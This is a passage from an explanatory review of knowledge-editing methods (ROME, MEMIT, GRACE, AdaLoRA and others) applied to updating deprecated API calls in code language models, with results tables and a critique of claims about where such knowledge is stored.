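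After each edit, they checked whether the model wrote the current call on the same prompt, on a reworded version of it, and in a different real function that needs the same call. They also checked whether its completions of five similar but unrelated prompts stayed the same. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, in percent. A completion counts as correct if it contains the right function name.

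| Method | Same prompt | Reworded prompt | Different function | Unrelated prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 43.8 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 91.4 |
| PMET | 5.9 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 96.2 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
| A-GRACE | 96.2 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 97.8 |
| Fine-tuning, one feed-forward layer | 58.4 | 48.8 | 16.2 | 96.9 |
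| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |

GRACE worked on the edited prompt and almost nowhere else, so even a reworded version apparently didn't trigger its memory. This makes it more likely that GRACE's scores on new uses in the other benchmark came largely from the unedited model.

AdaLoRA was the most effective of the existing methods, and it changes no feed-forward weights. It is a variant of LoRA that puts its add-on matrices in the attention modules of all layers and gives more capacity to the modules that matter most. But it also changed half of the unrelated completions.

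Lin and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing layers for each function. They computed the model's error on the tokens of the current call and averaged the squared gradients in each layer i:

Sᵢ = (1/n)·Σⱼ (∂L/∂wᵢⱼ)²

where the w are the layer's n editable weights. Layers with high scores for every function, which they call common layers, stayed frozen. The edit then changed only the remaining layers with high scores for the function in question. In Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 36 layers, they froze eight and edited eight. This version, AdaLoRA-L, kept 88% of the unrelated completions unchanged, up from 49%, and did slightly better in different functions. The other two models showed the same pattern.

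Lin and colleagues conclude that the method accurately identifies where the knowledge of each function is stored, but the scores don't establish this. The gradient shows where a small change would make the new call more likely, which may not be where the model stores the old one. Lin and colleagues also didn't compare the method with editing eight randomly chosen layers, even though editing fewer layers would reduce side effects by itself. There is some evidence that the choice of layers matters, since freezing more of the common layers preserved more of the unrelated completions when the number of edited layers was held fixed. But it also made edits succeed less often in different functions, so the common layers must contribute something that a new program needs.

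Every function in the benchmark was deprecated before the training cutoff of two of the three models, so their training data probably included both the old and new names. An edit to those models may only have had to shift a preference from one name to the other. The invented changes avoid this problem.

### Spread-out knowledge, poor methods or larger changes

The edits may have failed because a function's name and usage are spread over many weights, so that no small edit can reach them all. This would fit the success of AdaLoRA, which trains weights in every layer, and the finding that AdaLoRA-L became more effective in the two deeper models as the number of edited layers rose to eight. But if knowledge were spread out, edits should work on the edited prompt and fail in other programs. In Lin and colleagues' study, ROME failed on the edited prompt itself, where its formula is supposed to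 guarantee the new output. Either the search for v\* found no vector that produces the new call, or the layer's responses to the prompt were too far from k\*, and neither problem would be evidence of where the model stores `torch.svd`.

The methods explain more. ROME needs a subject, such as the Space Needle, and a prompt about it. Code has no equally clear equivalents, so Lin and colleagues used the preceding code as the key and the whole line containing the new call as the value. One vector at one token then has to produce many tokens.

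ROME's reliance on the subject causes errors even with ordinary facts, as Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Precise Localization of Memories*. When they edited models to change the host of the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, the models also answered "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Games. Pan and colleagues instead changed the output vectors of the few neurons that contributed most to the old answer. On one measure of how well edits preserved GPT-J's other answers, their method scored 84%, compared with 37% for ROME, 53% for MEMIT and 48% for PMET. An edit tied to the surrounding code might similarly make a model write the new call after any similar code.

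Neither code study used causal tracing to choose its layers. Both took them from earlier work, and Chhetri and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues' result as a reason not to trace. Layer 5 is a seventh of the way up Qwen2.5-Coder but more than a quarter of the way up CodeGemma, which has 18 layers. By contrast, *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) first traced the toy two-layer network it would edit, then edited the layer with the higher scores. Lin and colleagues say trying other layers and settings made little difference to ROME and its relatives, which weakens the criticism of borrowing layers from earlier work.

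The comparison with fine-tuning is the best evidence against the methods. In both studies, fine-tuning changed a single feed-forward layer, as ROME did, though a later one. In Lin and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuning produced the current call in 41% of other functions and left unrelated completions almost as stable as before (86.1%, against 86.4%). In CodeGemma, it produced the current call in 53% of other functions, but the stability of unrelated completions fell from 99.5% to 88.7%. So one feed-forward layer can hold an API change that partly carries over to new programs, despite ROME's failure. Given Hase and colleagues' result, though, neither fine-tuning's success in this layer nor AdaLoRA's in attention proves that the old call was stored where the change was made.

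A third explanation is that a program can depend on more than one changed fact. Renaming `tuple` changes a single name, but when `max` returns a pair, every later line that uses the result must change too. In Lin and colleagues' tests on different functions, Qwen2.5-Coder edited with AdaLoRA-L wrote the right function name 74% of the time, but the whole line matched the original only 21% of the time. A simple program that swaps the deprecated name for the current one and lets the unedited model finish the line reached 23%. The edit had evidently taught the model little about how to use the function beyond its name, though small models rarely reproduce more than 30% of lines exactly in any case.

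Comparing renamed functions with functions that return something new, in the same model and with the same method, would show how much of the failure comes from the size of the change. It could not explain why the models stopped solving some unrelated problems after a single ROME or MEMIT edit, because the solutions to those problems didn't need any changed function.
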